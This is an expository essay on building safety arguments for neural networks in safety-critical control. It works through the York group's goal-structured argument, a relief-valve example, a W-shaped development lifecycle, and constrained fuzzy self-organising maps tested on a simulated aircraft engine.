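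Kelly, Bate and colleagues, in *Building a Preliminary Safety Case*, applied the notation to an aircraft engine controller spread over several processors. Their top goal is that the design provides an acceptably safe platform for engine control. One goal beneath it is that the risk of an intolerable failure is sufficiently low. A context box defines "sufficient" as meeting a target of one failure in a million flight hours, because without a definition nobody could tell whether the evidence met the goal. They then split this goal into random hardware failures, for which they planned a fault tree (a diagram of the combinations of faults that lead to a failure), and systematic errors.

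Weaver, Despotou and colleagues, in *Combining Software Evidence*, explain that this kind of structure helps developers work out why they need each item of evidence and helps reviewers judge whether the set is complete. Reviewers still have to make that judgement themselves, because a neatly drawn diagram can lack a sub-goal without the notation revealing it.

GSN spread well beyond York. The *Tornado Safety Case Report* (2004), for a military aircraft, has an annex that explains the symbols, and the Safety-Critical Systems Club maintains a definition of the notation in its *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard* (2021).

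### The top goal

The top goal of the York argument, G1, is that the neural network is acceptably safe to perform a specified function in a safety-critical context. Three context notes qualify this goal. C1 requires the engineer to name the type of network, such as a multi-layer perceptron. C2 restricts networks to problems where conventional software cannot offer the same advantages. The relief valve would fail this condition, because a lookup table can hold all eight combinations of its yes/no inputs. It is still a useful example because its arithmetic is simple enough to show what each goal requires.

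C3 defines "acceptably safe" as satisfying the safety criteria, which are the four sub-goals G2 to G5. This is circular, because G1 is then true by definition whenever the four sub-goals hold, whatever the remaining risk. In the aero-engine argument, by contrast, engineers can compare the system with a failure rate, and according to the diagram, the customer makes the final decision on what is acceptable. In *Developing artificial neural networks for safety critical systems*, the 2007 account of the work, C3 refers instead to the kind of argument that supports the criteria, with a preference for white-box analysis, but it still sets no level of risk. The case for G1 therefore depends entirely on whether the four sub-goals cover everything that could go wrong.

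The diagram stops at these sub-goals and contains no solutions. Under Defence Standard 00-55, it could form part of a preliminary safety case, the first of three versions that developers issue as a project advances. Kelly and colleagues explain that writing one before there is a detailed design lets developers agree with the regulator on what they will have to show. Otherwise they may find a gap at the end and have to redesign the system, as happened at a plant on the Sellafield nuclear site in Britain. Writing one early matters even more for a network than for ordinary software, because some types of network may never yield the evidence the argument needs.

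### Four goals for a relief valve

In the 2003 version, G2 requires the network's functions to have been "correctly mapped", meaning that each input produces the output the desired function would give. The valve network with weights of 2 for high temperature (H), 4 for high pressure (P) and 2 for a failed pump (F), and a threshold of 5, meets this goal for all eight input combinations. The network that opens the valve whenever any two inputs are on fails to meet it, because it opens the valve needlessly when only H and F are on.

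By 2007, the goal's wording had changed from "correctly" to "safely", which Kurd, Kelly and Austin explain as controlling the hazards associated with the mapping. The any-two network passes under the new wording because opening the valve needlessly only wastes fluid. The faulty network from the plant records, whose weight on F is 0.5, fails under both wordings because it leaves the valve shut for P and F. The newer wording suits safety engineering better and makes the goal easier to check, because it requires a list of dangerous errors instead of the whole desired function.

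Kurd and Kelly wanted evidence from an analysis of the individual units and weights, not just from a study of how the outputs respond to changes in the inputs. For the valve, this analysis consists of three sums. The total minus the threshold is 1 for H and P, 1 for P and F, and 3 for all three inputs, so the valve opens in every case where it must. Larger networks would need extracted rules or proofs. Kurd and Kelly also suggested dividing a network into modules with recognisable functions, so that an engineer could examine smaller parts.

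C4, a context note to G2, allows the network to cover only part of the desired function. Engineers could then certify it if they had identified and dealt with all the hazards in that part. The 2007 paper calls this approach "partial-but-safe". It is a realistic concession for tasks that nobody can fully specify.

Partial certification is useful, however, only if another component recognises inputs outside the certified part and responds safely. Suppose the engineers certify the valve network only for the seven combinations in the plant records. The faulty network qualifies because its output is correct for all seven. But its output for the eighth leaves the valve shut while pressure builds in a cool tank with a failed pump. The other component would have to recognise that combination and open the valve. Kurd and Kelly propose such a component, a "gating network" that accepts data only from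 a validated region. They propose it under G4, which they describe as optional, but a partly certified network needs the gating network.

G3 requires the network's observable behaviour, meaning its outputs for given inputs, to be predictable and repeatable. Learning can therefore change the weights as long as the outputs remain valid. For example, doubling every weight and the threshold of the valve unit leaves all eight decisions the same. "Repeatable" means that an output that was valid before further learning does not become wrong afterwards. Training the faulty network on the missing combination made the valve open for high pressure alone, which violated this requirement as originally stated. In 2007 the York group listed the corresponding failure as a safe output becoming hazardous, which would exclude this needless opening.

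Testing cannot establish G3 for a network that learns in service, because each test applies only to the weights the network had at the time. The York group instead proposed constraining the network's behaviour, using constraints from the hazard analysis. For the valve, the training program could calculate the same three sums after every proposed step and reject the step if any sum was at or below the threshold. The network starts safe and every accepted step keeps it safe, which proves that no sequence of training examples can make it leave the valve shut when these inputs call for opening.

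G4 requires the network to tolerate faults in its inputs, which a context note, C6, defines as inputs outside the specified set. If the valve's pressure reading ranges from 0 to 1 and a broken wire produces −0.2, the network will treat this as very low pressure and keep the valve shut. A simple range check could catch the reading and open the valve. G4 also covers training examples that do not represent the desired function, such as a record with the wrong answer. The network must either detect and suppress them or remain in a safe state, which includes keeping its weights safe. Kurd and Kelly considered the goal optional because in some applications engineers may be able to show that the inputs will not be flawed.

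G5 requires the network not to create hazardous outputs, whatever the integrity of its inputs. It overlaps with G2, as both papers acknowledge, but it allows evidence that treats the network as a black box. Engineers could limit the output, for example by setting a maximum for a network that controls fuel flow, or monitor it with a separate device. A limit would not work for the valve, because "open" and "shut" are both normal outputs and the danger depends on the state of the tank. A monitor for the valve would need its own pressure and pump signals, like a conventional interlock circuit. The overlap is useful here because the interlock would still act if the G2 analysis contained a mistake.

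### Are the four goals enough?

To argue that the goals are complete, Kurd, Kelly and Austin list the faults that can arise in a network and the failure modes that each goal addresses. A fault is a defect, such as a wrong weight, and a failure mode is the way its effect appears.

| Goal | Main faults | Failure modes |
|---|---|---|
| G2, safe mapping | A wrong weight or other parameter; a structure that cannot learn the function; units that activate at the wrong time; missing or misplaced connections | A potentially hazardous output for a valid input; an output that jumps as the input varies |
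| G3, repeatable behaviour | Learning makes a safe output hazardous; an added unit exceeds the memory; internal changes slow the response; the network cannot learn its examples | A newly hazardous output; memory overflow; an excessive change in response time; training that runs out of time |
| G4, input faults | An input outside the valid area | A potentially hazardous output |
| G5, hazardous outputs | Any fault in the network, seen from outside | A potentially hazardous output; a missing output or one outside the safe region |

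The list covers the valve's earlier problems. The weight of 0.5 on F is a wrong parameter, and the lack of a unit for a second rule is a faulty structure. But the list identifies only where a fault is in the network, not what caused it. The weight was wrong because the plant records lacked one combination, and incomplete data is not among the faults under G2. The group left that problem to the hazard analysis in its lifecycle.

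An input can also be wrong while inside the specified set. Suppose the pump has failed in a cool tank and the pressure sensor sticks at 0.3 while the real pressure climbs to 0.95. The sound network calculates 1.2 + 2 − 5 = −1.8 and keeps the valve shut, which is the right answer for a pressure of 0.3, and the tank bursts. All four goals are still satisfied. G2 and G3 hold, G4 holds because 0.3 is an ordinary reading, and G5 holds because the 2003 definition of a hazardous output is one outside a specified set or the target function.

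The explanation of G5 goes further than its definition, because it rules out hazardous outputs whatever the integrity of the input. No network using only these three readings can meet that requirement unless it always opens the valve. The 2007 paper uses the phrase "valid area of the data space", which engineers could interpret broadly enough to exclude implausible combinations. That would catch some bad readings, but a pressure of 0.3 with a failed pump may be quite normal. A second pressure sensor would be a much better defence, and the safety argument would then have to cover the sensors as well as the network.

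The list can also be tested against the aero-engine work, in which Kelly and colleagues define an intolerable failure of the controller as an output that is missing (omission), uncalled for (commission), wrong (value) or at the wrong time (timing). The York goals cover the first three. They cover timing only as a change in the network's response time beyond an acceptable limit, which the 2007 paper places under learning. Read literally, the goals miss a network that is too slow from the start. If the valve must open within one second and the network has always taken three, its response time has not changed. An ordinary timing test would find this problem, so the gap is easy to fill.

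How long an error lasts can matter as well. Kelly and colleagues point out that a brief error in fuel demand is unlikely to overheat an engine, because the engine's mass takes time to heat up, but the same error could be dangerous if it persisted. A brief error that deploys a thrust reverser in flight can be catastrophic, as in the Lauda Air 767 disaster. The York definition of a hazardous output does not distinguish between brief and persistent errors, although the failure modes under G2 do include outputs that fluctuate dangerously. An engineer would have to add durations for each application.

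None of these gaps invalidates the scheme, because Kurd, Kelly and Austin present the criteria as a flexible set and expect engineers to add to it when a particular type of network introduces new kinds of fault. The argument is therefore a starting checklist, and each project still has to show that its own version is complete.

### Evidence from the process or the product

The aero-engine safety case combines process-based arguments, which rest on how the developers built the system, with product-based arguments, which rest on properties of the finished system. To argue from the process that systematic errors are rare enough, Kelly and colleagues planned to follow the most demanding development level of DO-178B, the civil aviation software standard. They also planned to calculate the controller's worst-case timing from the finished design, as product evidence that it will meet its deadlines.

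The York group preferred product-based arguments for neural networks because process-based ones show only that someone carried out a procedure. In the valve example, a team could follow the same careful procedure and keep equally good documents at two plants, yet produce the sound network at the first and the faulty one at the second because the second plant's records lacked one combination. Checking the three sums would distinguish the two networks immediately.

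In 1996 Bedford, Morgan and Austin proposed requirements for a standard to certify neural networks in safety-critical applications. In their 2007 paper, Kurd, Kelly and Austin objected that many of these requirements concerned team management and coding, including the use of formal methods, with no clear reasoning about how they made the network's behaviour safer. Jim Austin was an author of both papers, so this was partly a change in the group's own approach.

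Kurd and Kelly objected to Rodvold's 1999 development process not only because it needed a complete specification and relied on documents, but also because they thought it paid too much attention to non-functional properties, such as memory and running time, when it should have constrained what the network could learn. But three of the four failure modes they list under G3 also concern memory or time. In 1996, Wen, Callahan and Napolitano of West Virginia University had tried to develop a verifiable network by refining a partial specification. Kurd and Kelly cited this work as a possible basis for certifying a network that covers only part of the desired function.

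The preference for product evidence has limits. The 2007 paper describes standards as moving away from process-based arguments, but much of IEC 61508's software part consists of recommended development techniques. Some claims in the York argument also depend on people and procedures. An engineer can prove from the weights that a network obeys its constraints, but to judge whether the hazard analysis found every hazard, an assessor has to consider who did the analysis and how.

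The group still accepted some process evidence. Kurd and Kelly wrote in 2003 that the two kinds of argument might be closely coupled, giving the example of formal languages that reduce mistakes when developers implement a network. The 2007 paper accepts process evidence where there is a clear argument for how it addresses a specific safety concern. Controlling the training data would qualify, for instance, if developers explained which wrong outputs this prevents.

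### The W-shaped lifecycle

To produce this evidence, the York group needed hazard analysis during training as well as before and after it. Ordinary software lifecycles have no stages for preparing data and training a network, so Kurd and Kelly published a lifecycle for hybrid networks in 2003. The 2007 paper describes it again. The lifecycle diagram has readable rules at the top and neural learning at the bottom, connected by rule insertion and extraction. Development goes down and up twice, forming a W.

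| Stage | What the developers do | Hazard analysis and its result |
|---|---|---|
| Initial rules | Turn incomplete requirements into if-then rules | Preliminary hazard identification lists the hazards; functional hazard analysis finds the critical rules, corrects the rule set and suggests targeted training examples |
| Insertion | Build a network from the corrected rules | The corrections become part of the network |
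| Dynamic learning | Train the network, changing its weights and, where necessary, its structure | Preliminary system safety assessment examines extracted rules between rounds of training and supplies corrections or new examples |
| Extraction and revision | Extract the refined rules and let experts edit them | A second functional hazard analysis decides how each rule may change in future |
| Reinsertion | Build the revised rules into a network | The permitted changes become limits on its parameters |
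| Static learning | Let the network adapt within the limits, if necessary while in service | The limits prevent the changes that the analysis ruled out |

For the valve, the requirements might be only that the tank must not burst and that the valve should not open too often. In preliminary hazard identification, the engineers list a rupture with the valve shut as the main hazard. The experts then write "open if H and P", which is all they know. In functional hazard analysis, the engineers examine how each rule could contribute to the rupture and mark this one as critical, because the tank could burst if the rule failed to apply. They might also notice that no rule mentions the pump, in which case they can add the missing rule or ask for training examples with a failed pump.

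If nobody notices, the developers insert the single rule and start dynamic learning, using records that include high pressure with a failed pump in a cool tank. Unlike KBANN's training, dynamic learning can add a unit for a new rule, so the network can learn "open if P and F" without distorting the old rule.

Between rounds of training, the engineers extract the rules and carry out the preliminary system safety assessment. They might find that a few mislabelled records have changed the first rule to "open if H and P and not F", which would keep the valve shut when the tank is hot, the pressure is high and the pump has failed. They can delete "not F" by hand, or collect correct examples of this situation and train the network further. They repeat the cycle until the rules are safe and the network performs well enough.

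This lets the engineers influence what the network learns, whereas an ordinary test set only measures the result. But it could be slow. Training may take hundreds of passes through the examples, and reviewing the rules for ten minutes after each of 500 passes would take about 83 hours. The engineers would more likely review the rules at intervals, which would be safe because the network is not yet in service.

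Reinsertion lets the developers build the second network from the approved rules alone, so anything that extraction missed is discarded with the first network. The York papers do not emphasise this advantage. A poor extraction may reduce performance, but it does not leave a hidden fault in the installed system, provided the engineers check that the new network computes the approved rules.

### Learning within limits

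Static learning fixes the network's structure but lets its weights change. The network cannot gain or lose units, and every parameter must stay within limits that the second functional hazard analysis supplies before deployment.

The single-unit valve network can show how a limit works. Suppose the pressure and temperature readings range from 0 to 1, the weights stay at 2, 4 and 2, and learning can change only the threshold, θ. When the pump has failed and the temperature reading is 0, the valve opens if 4P + 2 is greater than θ, where P is the pressure reading. At the original threshold of 5, the valve opens when P is above 0.75.

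Suppose the hazard analysis requires the valve to be open at any pressure of 0.9 or more when the pump has failed. Then θ must stay below 4 × 0.9 + 2 = 5.6. To avoid wasting fluid, the plant's owner also wants the valve to stay shut up to a pressure of 0.6 in the same conditions, so θ must be at least 4.4. Within these limits, the network can learn the best opening pressure from experience. The engineers know before installation that it will meet both requirements, whatever examples it receives.

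The York scheme offers a way to avoid endless revalidation under IEC 61508. Engineers analyse every permitted set of weights in advance, so they can present later adjustments as normal operation instead of software modifications. This reasoning is sound for the valve, but an assessor might not accept it under the standard, and the group's lifecycle paper reports no such assessment.

Static learning restricts a network less than freezing its weights would, but the trade-off between safety and performance that Kurd and Kelly acknowledged remains, and it gets worse as more parameters can change. If the weights on P and F can each vary by ±0.2, the engineer has to consider the worst combinations. To guarantee that the valve opens at a pressure of 0.9, the threshold θ must be below 3.8 × 0.9 + 1.8 = 5.22. To keep the valve shut up to 0.6, θ must be at least 4.2 × 0.6 + 2.2 = 4.72. The width of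 the permitted range for θ has shrunk from 1.2 to 0.5.

Engineers could recover some of this freedom by limiting the weights jointly. A high threshold is safe if the weights are also high, so the training program could check the two pressure requirements themselves after each step, rather than keep each number within its own range, which would allow every safe combination. But in a network with many units, this check could be as hard as proving a rule for the whole network, and the program would have to repeat it at each step. Separate ranges are more restrictive but take almost no time to check.

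Limits can also prevent the network from learning something true. If the owner replaces the tank with a stronger one that can safely stay closed at 0.95, examples from the new tank will raise the threshold only as far as its limit, and the valve will keep opening earlier than necessary. This is the right outcome until someone repeats the hazard analysis, because the network cannot distinguish a stronger tank from a series of misleading examples. The lifecycle lets engineers extract the adapted rules at any time, so they could see that the threshold had reached its limit and investigate.

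The reverse change is more dangerous. Suppose corrosion weakens the tank until it can burst at 0.85. The old limits still allow a threshold of 5.5, which opens the valve only above 0.875, so the tank can burst before the valve opens even though the network satisfies every constraint. Developers want networks to learn in service because the plant or its surroundings may change, but the same changes can invalidate the analysis behind the limits. Extracting the rules again would not reveal the corrosion, because only the tank has changed. The engineers would need to inspect the tank and treat its strength as an assumption of the safety case.

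The York group chose an application in which this issue is hard to avoid. Kurd and Kelly (2005), in *Using Safety Critical Artificial Neural Networks in Gas Turbine Aero-Engine Control*, applied the lifecycle to an engine controller that adapts as the engine degrades, and tried it on a simulated engine. A worn engine may respond differently from a new one to the same fuel flow, so the hazard analysis has to find limits that are safe at every stage of wear but leave the controller enough room to adapt. The 2003 lifecycle did not specify a type of network that could adapt within such limits. Kurd and Kelly (2007), in *Using fuzzy self-organising maps for safety critical systems*, chose one whose rules contain numbers that engineers can limit directly.

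## Fuzzy self-organising maps with safety constraints

The York group chose the fuzzy self-organising map (FSOM) for its lifecycle, a network in which each unit is a readable rule. The FSOM combines Kohonen's self-organising map, which places units where the examples are, with fuzzy rules, which can apply to a degree.

### Kohonen's self-organising map

Teuvo Kohonen, a Finnish computer scientist, developed the self-organising map in the early 1980s. It looks for structure in examples that have no correct answers attached. Each unit i stores a position mᵢ among the possible inputs, and the units have fixed neighbours, like beads on a string. For each example x, the training program finds the unit nearest to it, called the winner, and moves the winner and its neighbours towards the example:

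new mᵢ = mᵢ + αhᵢ(x − mᵢ)

Here α sets the step size, and hᵢ is 1 for the winner and smaller for units further from it along the string. The program gradually reduces α and the number of neighbours that move.

Suppose three units are at 50, 65 and 90 degrees, and a thermometer reads 70. The unit at 65 is closest, so it wins. If α is 0.2 and h is one half for the neighbours, the winner moves to 66 and the others to 52 and 88. After thousands of readings, the units are concentrated where readings are common, and neighbouring units respond to similar temperatures. The self-organising network in NASA's F-15 programme belongs to the same family.

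A self-organising map assigns few units to rare conditions, which is a drawback for safety. If a tank spends 99% of its time near 60 degrees, most of the units will end up near that temperature, and a reading from an overheated tank may be far from any unit. The map also cannot control anything by itself, because it only identifies the unit nearest to its input.

### Rules that apply by degrees

An ordinary rule such as "if the temperature is above 70, open the valve" switches abruptly at 70. Fuzzy sets, which Lotfi Zadeh introduced in 1965, replace the sharp boundary with a degree of membership between 0 and 1. A common choice is a triangular set with a left edge l, a centre c and a right edge r. Membership rises in a straight line from 0 at l to 1 at c and falls back to 0 at r:

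μ(x) = (x − l)/(c − l) between l and c, (r − x)/(r − c) between c and r, and 0 elsewhere

A fuzzy rule uses fuzzy sets as its conditions. The degree to which its conditions hold is the rule's strength. If a rule has two conditions that hold to degrees 0.5 and 0.8, designers usually take either the smaller number, 0.5, or the product, 0.4, as the rule's strength.

Several rules can apply at once, so the system needs a way to combine them. The usual way is a weighted average in which wᵢ is the strength of rule i and yᵢ is its output:

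y = Σwᵢyᵢ / Σwᵢ

For example, two rules might control a valve whose opening ranges from 0 (shut) to 1 (fully open). Rule A covers 40 to 80 degrees with its centre at 60 and sets the opening to 0.2. Rule B covers 60 to 100 degrees with its centre at 80 and sets the opening to 0.6. At 70 degrees both rules have strength 0.5, so the output is (0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.6)/1 = 0.4. At 75 degrees A has strength 0.25 and B has 0.75, so the output is 0.5. The valve therefore opens smoothly between 60 and 80 degrees, although the engineer wrote only two rules.

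### Vuorimaa's network of rules

In 1994 Petri Vuorimaa of Tampere University of Technology in Finland replaced the units of Kohonen's map with fuzzy rules and took the weighted average of the rules' outputs as the map's output. In training, the program first placed the centres of the fuzzy sets with Kohonen's method, then built a set around each centre and gave each rule an output, and finally adjusted the sets to reduce the error. The last two stages require examples with correct answers, which Kohonen's original map does not need.

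The York group used an extended version with six layers. The first passes on the sensor readings, the second calculates the memberships, and the third combines them into a strength for each rule. The fourth divides each strength by the total. The fifth calculates the rules' outputs, and the sixth adds these together in proportion to the rules' strengths. A rule's output can also vary with the inputs, so that a single rule can follow a slope. This form, yᵢ = aᵢ,₀ + aᵢ,₁x₁ + aᵢ,₂x₂ + …, is named after the researchers Takagi and Sugeno.

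The program makes small adjustments in two phases. In the first, it keeps the sets fixed and changes the outputs by gradient descent. A rule's constant output changes by η(t − y)wᵢ/Σw, where t is the correct answer and η is the step size. If the valve should have opened to 0.5 at 70 degrees and η is 0.5, A's output rises from 0.2 to 0.225 and B's from 0.6 to 0.625, so the network's output becomes 0.425. In the second phase, the program keeps the outputs fixed and moves the edges of the sets. With the original outputs, moving A's right edge from 80 to 78 reduces A's strength at 70 degrees to 0.44 and raises the network's output to 0.41.

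These adjustments are local. Correcting an error at 50 degrees changes only rule A, because rule B does not apply there, so the output at 85 degrees stays the same. But in the relief-valve network with three yes/no inputs, correcting one answer made another wrong, because every case with high pressure used the same weight. Further training can still undo what a fuzzy rule has learned, but only within the range that the rule covers.

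Rule extraction also becomes trivial, because engineers can read the rules directly from the network's parameters. The extracted rules have perfect fidelity if they are recorded along with how the network combines them. Engineers still have to read overlapping rules together, since neither "near 60, open to 0.2" nor "near 80, open to 0.6" alone determines the output at 70 degrees.

### Limits on learning

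Fuzzy rules are readable but not necessarily safe, since training can change their parameters to any value. The York group used the name safety critical artificial neural network (SCANN) for an FSOM whose learning is limited by safety constraints. They defined it in two conference papers in 2004, one written with Austin, and in the later journal article on fuzzy self-organising maps. In that article Kurd and Kelly claim that the SCANN allows "certified learning and generalisation for high criticality roles". The idea is that an assessor approves the constraints once, and the network can then learn anything within them.

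Suppose hazard analysis allows A's output to vary only between 0.1 and 0.3, and B's between 0.5 and 0.7. As long as the rules' input ranges stay fixed, the two rules count equally at 70 degrees. The lowest output there is then (0.1 + 0.5)/2 = 0.3 and the highest is (0.3 + 0.7)/2 = 0.5. No training example, however wrong, can push the output beyond these limits.

If learning can also move the edges of the rules' ranges, limits on the outputs are not enough. Suppose it narrows A's range to between 50 and 70 degrees and B's to between 70 and 90. At exactly 70 degrees both rules have zero strength, so the weighted average divides zero by zero and the output is undefined, even though both rules are within their output limits. The software might return zero and shut the valve. A program can at least detect that the total strength is zero and switch to a safe action. The faulty valve network trained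 on plant records gave no such warning when it reached a case its training had not covered.

Kurd and Kelly's engine study lists eight failure modes for a SCANN's output, in four pairs, and the constraints meant to prevent each.

| Failure mode | Main constraints |
|---|---|
| The output is too high or too low | Each rule's output stays within its own limits, and so do the edges of its sets |
| The output is missing, or appears when it should not | Every valid input belongs to at least one set, and no input outside the valid range belongs to any |
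| The output moves in the wrong direction | The slope of each rule, and of the join between rules, has the required sign |
| The output changes too quickly or too slowly | The same slopes stay within a maximum and, where necessary, a minimum |

The last two rows need their own constraints because an output can stay within its limits and change dangerously fast. If A covers 40 to 71 degrees and B covers 69 to 100, the output rises from 0.2 to 0.6 within two degrees, ten times as steeply as before. A small fluctuation in temperature could then swing the valve back and forth.

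Kurd and Kelly therefore replaced the weighted average with a function that joins one rule to the next. Across the overlap, the function runs from the left-hand rule's value at the start to the right-hand rule's value at the end. Engineers can check the slope of this join directly. To ensure there is only one join, at most two rules may apply at any point, and no rule's range may lie entirely inside another's.

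Suppose the join is a straight line, and learning must keep B's left edge between 60 and 64 degrees and A's right edge between 76 and 80. The overlap is then at least 12 degrees wide. The two outputs can differ by at most 0.7 − 0.1 = 0.6, so the valve opening never changes by more than 0.05 per degree. Letting the edges move also widens the range of possible outputs at 70 degrees, from 0.3–0.5 to 0.25–0.55. Without any limits on the edges, the output there could be anything from 0.1 to 0.7, or there could be no output at all.

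The valve's limits would still not satisfy a SCANN's constraints, which require overlapping rules to have overlapping output limits so that neighbouring rules can give the same value where they meet. Widening the limits to between 0.1 and 0.45 for A and between 0.35 and 0.7 for B would meet this requirement. But learning could then set A to 0.45 and B to 0.35, which would make the valve close slightly as the tank grew hotter, so the constraint on direction has to rule out that combination.

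To enforce the constraints during learning, the program applies each proposed step to a temporary copy of the network. If the copy satisfies every constraint, it replaces the original. Otherwise the program discards the copy and saves the example to try again later, when the step size has shrunk. For instance, if A's output is 0.29 and its upper limit is 0.3, the program would reject a step of 0.025 but could later accept one of 0.005. The engine study also constrained dynamic learning, which adds new rules. It refused any new rule that broke a constraint, which is simpler than the alternative of giving the new rule the same limits as the existing rules around it.

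### What the constraints prove

The proof that a SCANN keeps to its constraints is the one given earlier for the relief valve. The network starts within the constraints, and the program accepts only steps that keep it there. The checks take little computation because the program only compares each rule's numbers with their limits and each rule with its neighbours.

The proof covers the network's output for a given reading, but not the reading itself. Kurd and Kelly state that constraints on the inputs lie outside the SCANN's scope, so a stuck sensor is as dangerous here as it was for the relief valve.

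The proof also does not cover sudden changes caused by learning. At a steady 50 degrees, only rule A applies. A single large learning step could move its output from 0.1 to 0.3, which is still within its limits, and the valve would jump although the temperature had not changed. The listed constraints govern how the output varies with the reading, but not how far it can move in one learning step. Engineers could prevent such jumps with a small step size or an extra constraint.

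Most importantly, the proof does not show that the limits are safe for the plant. If an opening of 0.3 at 70 degrees is too small to relieve the pressure, the tank can burst even if the network obeys every constraint. Kurd and Kelly call the choice of appropriate safety requirements the only major challenge in their lifecycle, but consider it no different from choosing them for conventional software. This understates the difficulty, because engineers have to show that every function within a SCANN's limits is safe, rather than the one fixed function of a conventional controller.

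### A simulated aircraft engine

Kurd and Kelly tried the approach on a model of the Rolls-Royce Spey, a gas-turbine aircraft engine. Their paper appeared in the conference proceedings *Computer Safety, Reliability, and Security* (2005), edited by Winther, Gran and Dahll. QinetiQ, a British defence technology company, funded the work and supplied the engine model. All the results come from simulation.

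The network controlled the inlet guide vanes, which direct incoming air onto the compressor's rotating blades. If the air meets the blades at the wrong angle, the compressor can stall and the engine can surge. A surge is a violent pulsation of the airflow that can cut thrust or destroy the engine. The other hazards were overheated turbine blades and shafts that turn too fast.

This is a simple task for a network, with one input and one output. The standard controller holds the vanes at 32° when the engine's high-pressure shaft turns at less than 78% of its rated speed, and at 10° when it turns at more than 91%. Between those speeds, the angle falls linearly, by about 1.7° per percentage point. This kind of controller cannot prevent every surge, but it keeps the engine near a known safe line.

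Kurd and Kelly first applied five guide words, such as "more" and "reverse", to the vane angle and its rate of change. All ten combinations could lead to a stall, a surge or overheated blades. They then analysed each rule in the same way to find its limits.

They started with two rules, one for low speeds and one for very high speeds, and left the speeds in between without a rule of their own. The training examples were 91 evenly spaced points from the standard schedule. After 50 passes, the network had added two rules, reaching the maximum of four they had set to keep it readable. The four rules met all the requirements defined so far, but the two new rules did not yet have limits.

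A second hazard analysis supplied those limits, and the next check found faults, so the network was trained further. In the published rules, three rules apply at once between 75% and 77% of full speed, although the constraints allow no more than two. Several edges and angles are also outside the new limits.

| Rule for | Speeds at which it may apply | Permitted vane angle | Permitted change per point of speed |
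|---|---|---|---|
| Low speed | 19.9% to 77% | 25.3° to 32° | none |
| Medium speed | 70% to 83% | 17° to 30° | a fall of 1° to 2° |
| High speed | 80% to 91% | 9.87° to 20° | a fall of 1° to 2° |
| Very high speed | 88% to 115.1% | 9.87° to 15° | none |

At half speed only the first rule can apply, so the vanes must stay between 25.3° and 32°. The engine model's built-in limiter allowed anything from 0° to 40° at every speed, which is much weaker protection. Engineers could get the same bounds on the angle by putting a limiter with speed-dependent limits around any network, but the SCANN also controls the slope and provides rules that people can read.

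Such limits are also easy to get wrong. As printed, they exclude part of the schedule that the study treats as safe. At 84% speed the standard schedule sets the vanes to about 22°, but only the high-speed rule can apply there, and its output may not exceed 20°. This is not evidence of a dangerous design, because Kurd and Kelly offer the numbers only as examples, since the engine model contains deliberate inaccuracies. But for a real engine, someone would have to catch such mistakes before anyone could rely on the proof.

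They trained the constrained network on four sets of examples. One followed the standard schedule, and another followed a schedule hand-tuned to increase thrust. The other two contained deliberately hazardous examples, and with one of these sets they also made the learning steps so large that training never settled. They then ran each version through a simulated worst case, a large acceleration followed by a large deceleration. The surge margin in the table measures how far a compressor is from stalling.

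| Training examples | High-pressure surge margin (at least 5%) | Low-pressure surge margin (at least 5%) | High-pressure shaft speed (at most 101%) | Low-pressure shaft speed (at most 101%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard schedule | 6.96% | 10.6% | 100.5% | 91.8% |
| Hand-tuned schedule | 5.19% | 9.5% | 100.5% | 91.8% |
| Hazardous | 7.39% | 10.51% | 100.6% | 89.29% |
| Hazardous, unstable training | 5.17% | 9.48% | 100.5% | 91.9% |

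All four versions met the criteria. Turbine blade temperature also stayed within its limit, with peaks between 1,544 and 1,559°C against a maximum of 1,713°C. The graph of the same temperature runs only from 700 to 950°C, so the figures in the table are probably in Fahrenheit.

The hand-tuned schedule raised average thrust by about 6%, from 20.1 to 21.3 kilonewtons, but reduced the surge margin from 1.96 percentage points above the minimum to 0.19. Whether the result is safe therefore depends heavily on where the minimum lies. In a later paper, *Establishing a Framework for Dynamic Risk Management in ‘Intelligent’ Aero-Engine Control*, Kurd, Kelly and colleagues give 6.6% as the objective for both surge margins in ordinary operation. The standard schedule would meet that objective, but the hand-tuned one would not.

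The hazardous examples are the better test of the constraints, because they show that bad data did not lead to a dangerous result in this simulation. However, Kurd and Kelly do not report a run with the constraints switched off, so nobody can tell how much danger the constraints prevented, or whether the engine would have stayed within its criteria without them. The four versions are also a tiny sample of the schedules that the limits permit, and each was tested on a single manoeuvre.

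The published results are for an engine without degradation, so they do not demonstrate adaptation to wear, which was one of the study's motivations. The researchers tuned the better schedule themselves, and the network only copied it. To adapt in service, the network would need new examples of how the vanes should move as the engine aged. Kurd and Kelly acknowledge that these are hard to generate, because a change that increases thrust can raise blade temperatures or cause other problems. They suggest that a genetic algorithm, which improves candidate schedules over many generations, could provide the examples. The constraints would protect the engine if some of those examples were bad.

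They also propose a more modest advisory role, which does not require trusting the network to control the engine. The network would learn from the actual positions of the vanes, which can differ from the positions the controller requested. If the examples repeatedly pushed the network against its limits, the data could be poor or the mechanism moving the vanes could be failing. Maintenance staff could examine a log of the rejected steps.

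### When the engine leaves its limits behind

In their later paper, Kurd and colleagues accept that a SCANN's fixed limits may "instantly become invalid" in unexpected conditions, such as sudden and severe blade wear.

Their main example is an aircraft about to collide with something. In ordinary flight the controller should keep a surge margin of 6.6%, but to avoid the collision the pilot needs maximum thrust at once. A margin of 1% may then be safer, even though it increases the risk of damaging the engine. A network confined to its ordinary limits would not allow the extra thrust, and loosening those limits permanently would reduce protection on every ordinary flight.

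Kurd and colleagues propose a system that would revise the limits in flight. One layer would rank the current risks and decide which objectives matter most. It would then search for suitable control schedules, using a detailed model of the engine to predict which would be dangerous and reject them. Another layer would put the chosen schedule into effect and replace it when conditions changed. The bottom layer would contain the adaptive controllers.

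This would solve the problem of outdated limits but lose much of the appeal of the SCANN's safety argument. Engineers could no longer approve one set of limits before deployment and rely on simple arithmetic afterwards. They would have to trust the sensors, the risk ranking, the search and above all the engine model, which must stay accurate while the engine is failing in ways nobody expected. The paper warns that a faulty model could lead to a schedule that makes matters worse, and that switching between sets of limits could cause a sudden spike in the output. It presents a framework and outlines a safety argument, and says much work remains.

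### More inputs, many more rules

The engine study needed four rules because it had one input. With several inputs, Kurd and Kelly's method creates a rule for every combination of fuzzy sets so that all valid combinations are covered. With five sets per input, three inputs require 5³ = 125 rules and ten require 5¹⁰ = 9,765,625. An engineer reviewing one rule a minute would need about two hours for three inputs and 78 years of full-time work for ten.

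Each rule also needs its own output limits. A controller with ten inputs would need more than 19 million numbers, each of which would have to be justified in the safety case. Software could derive many of them from general principles, but the assessor would then have to trust those principles and the software instead of reading the rules. Kurd and colleagues concede that it is impractical for safety engineers to determine such limits for controllers with multiple inputs.

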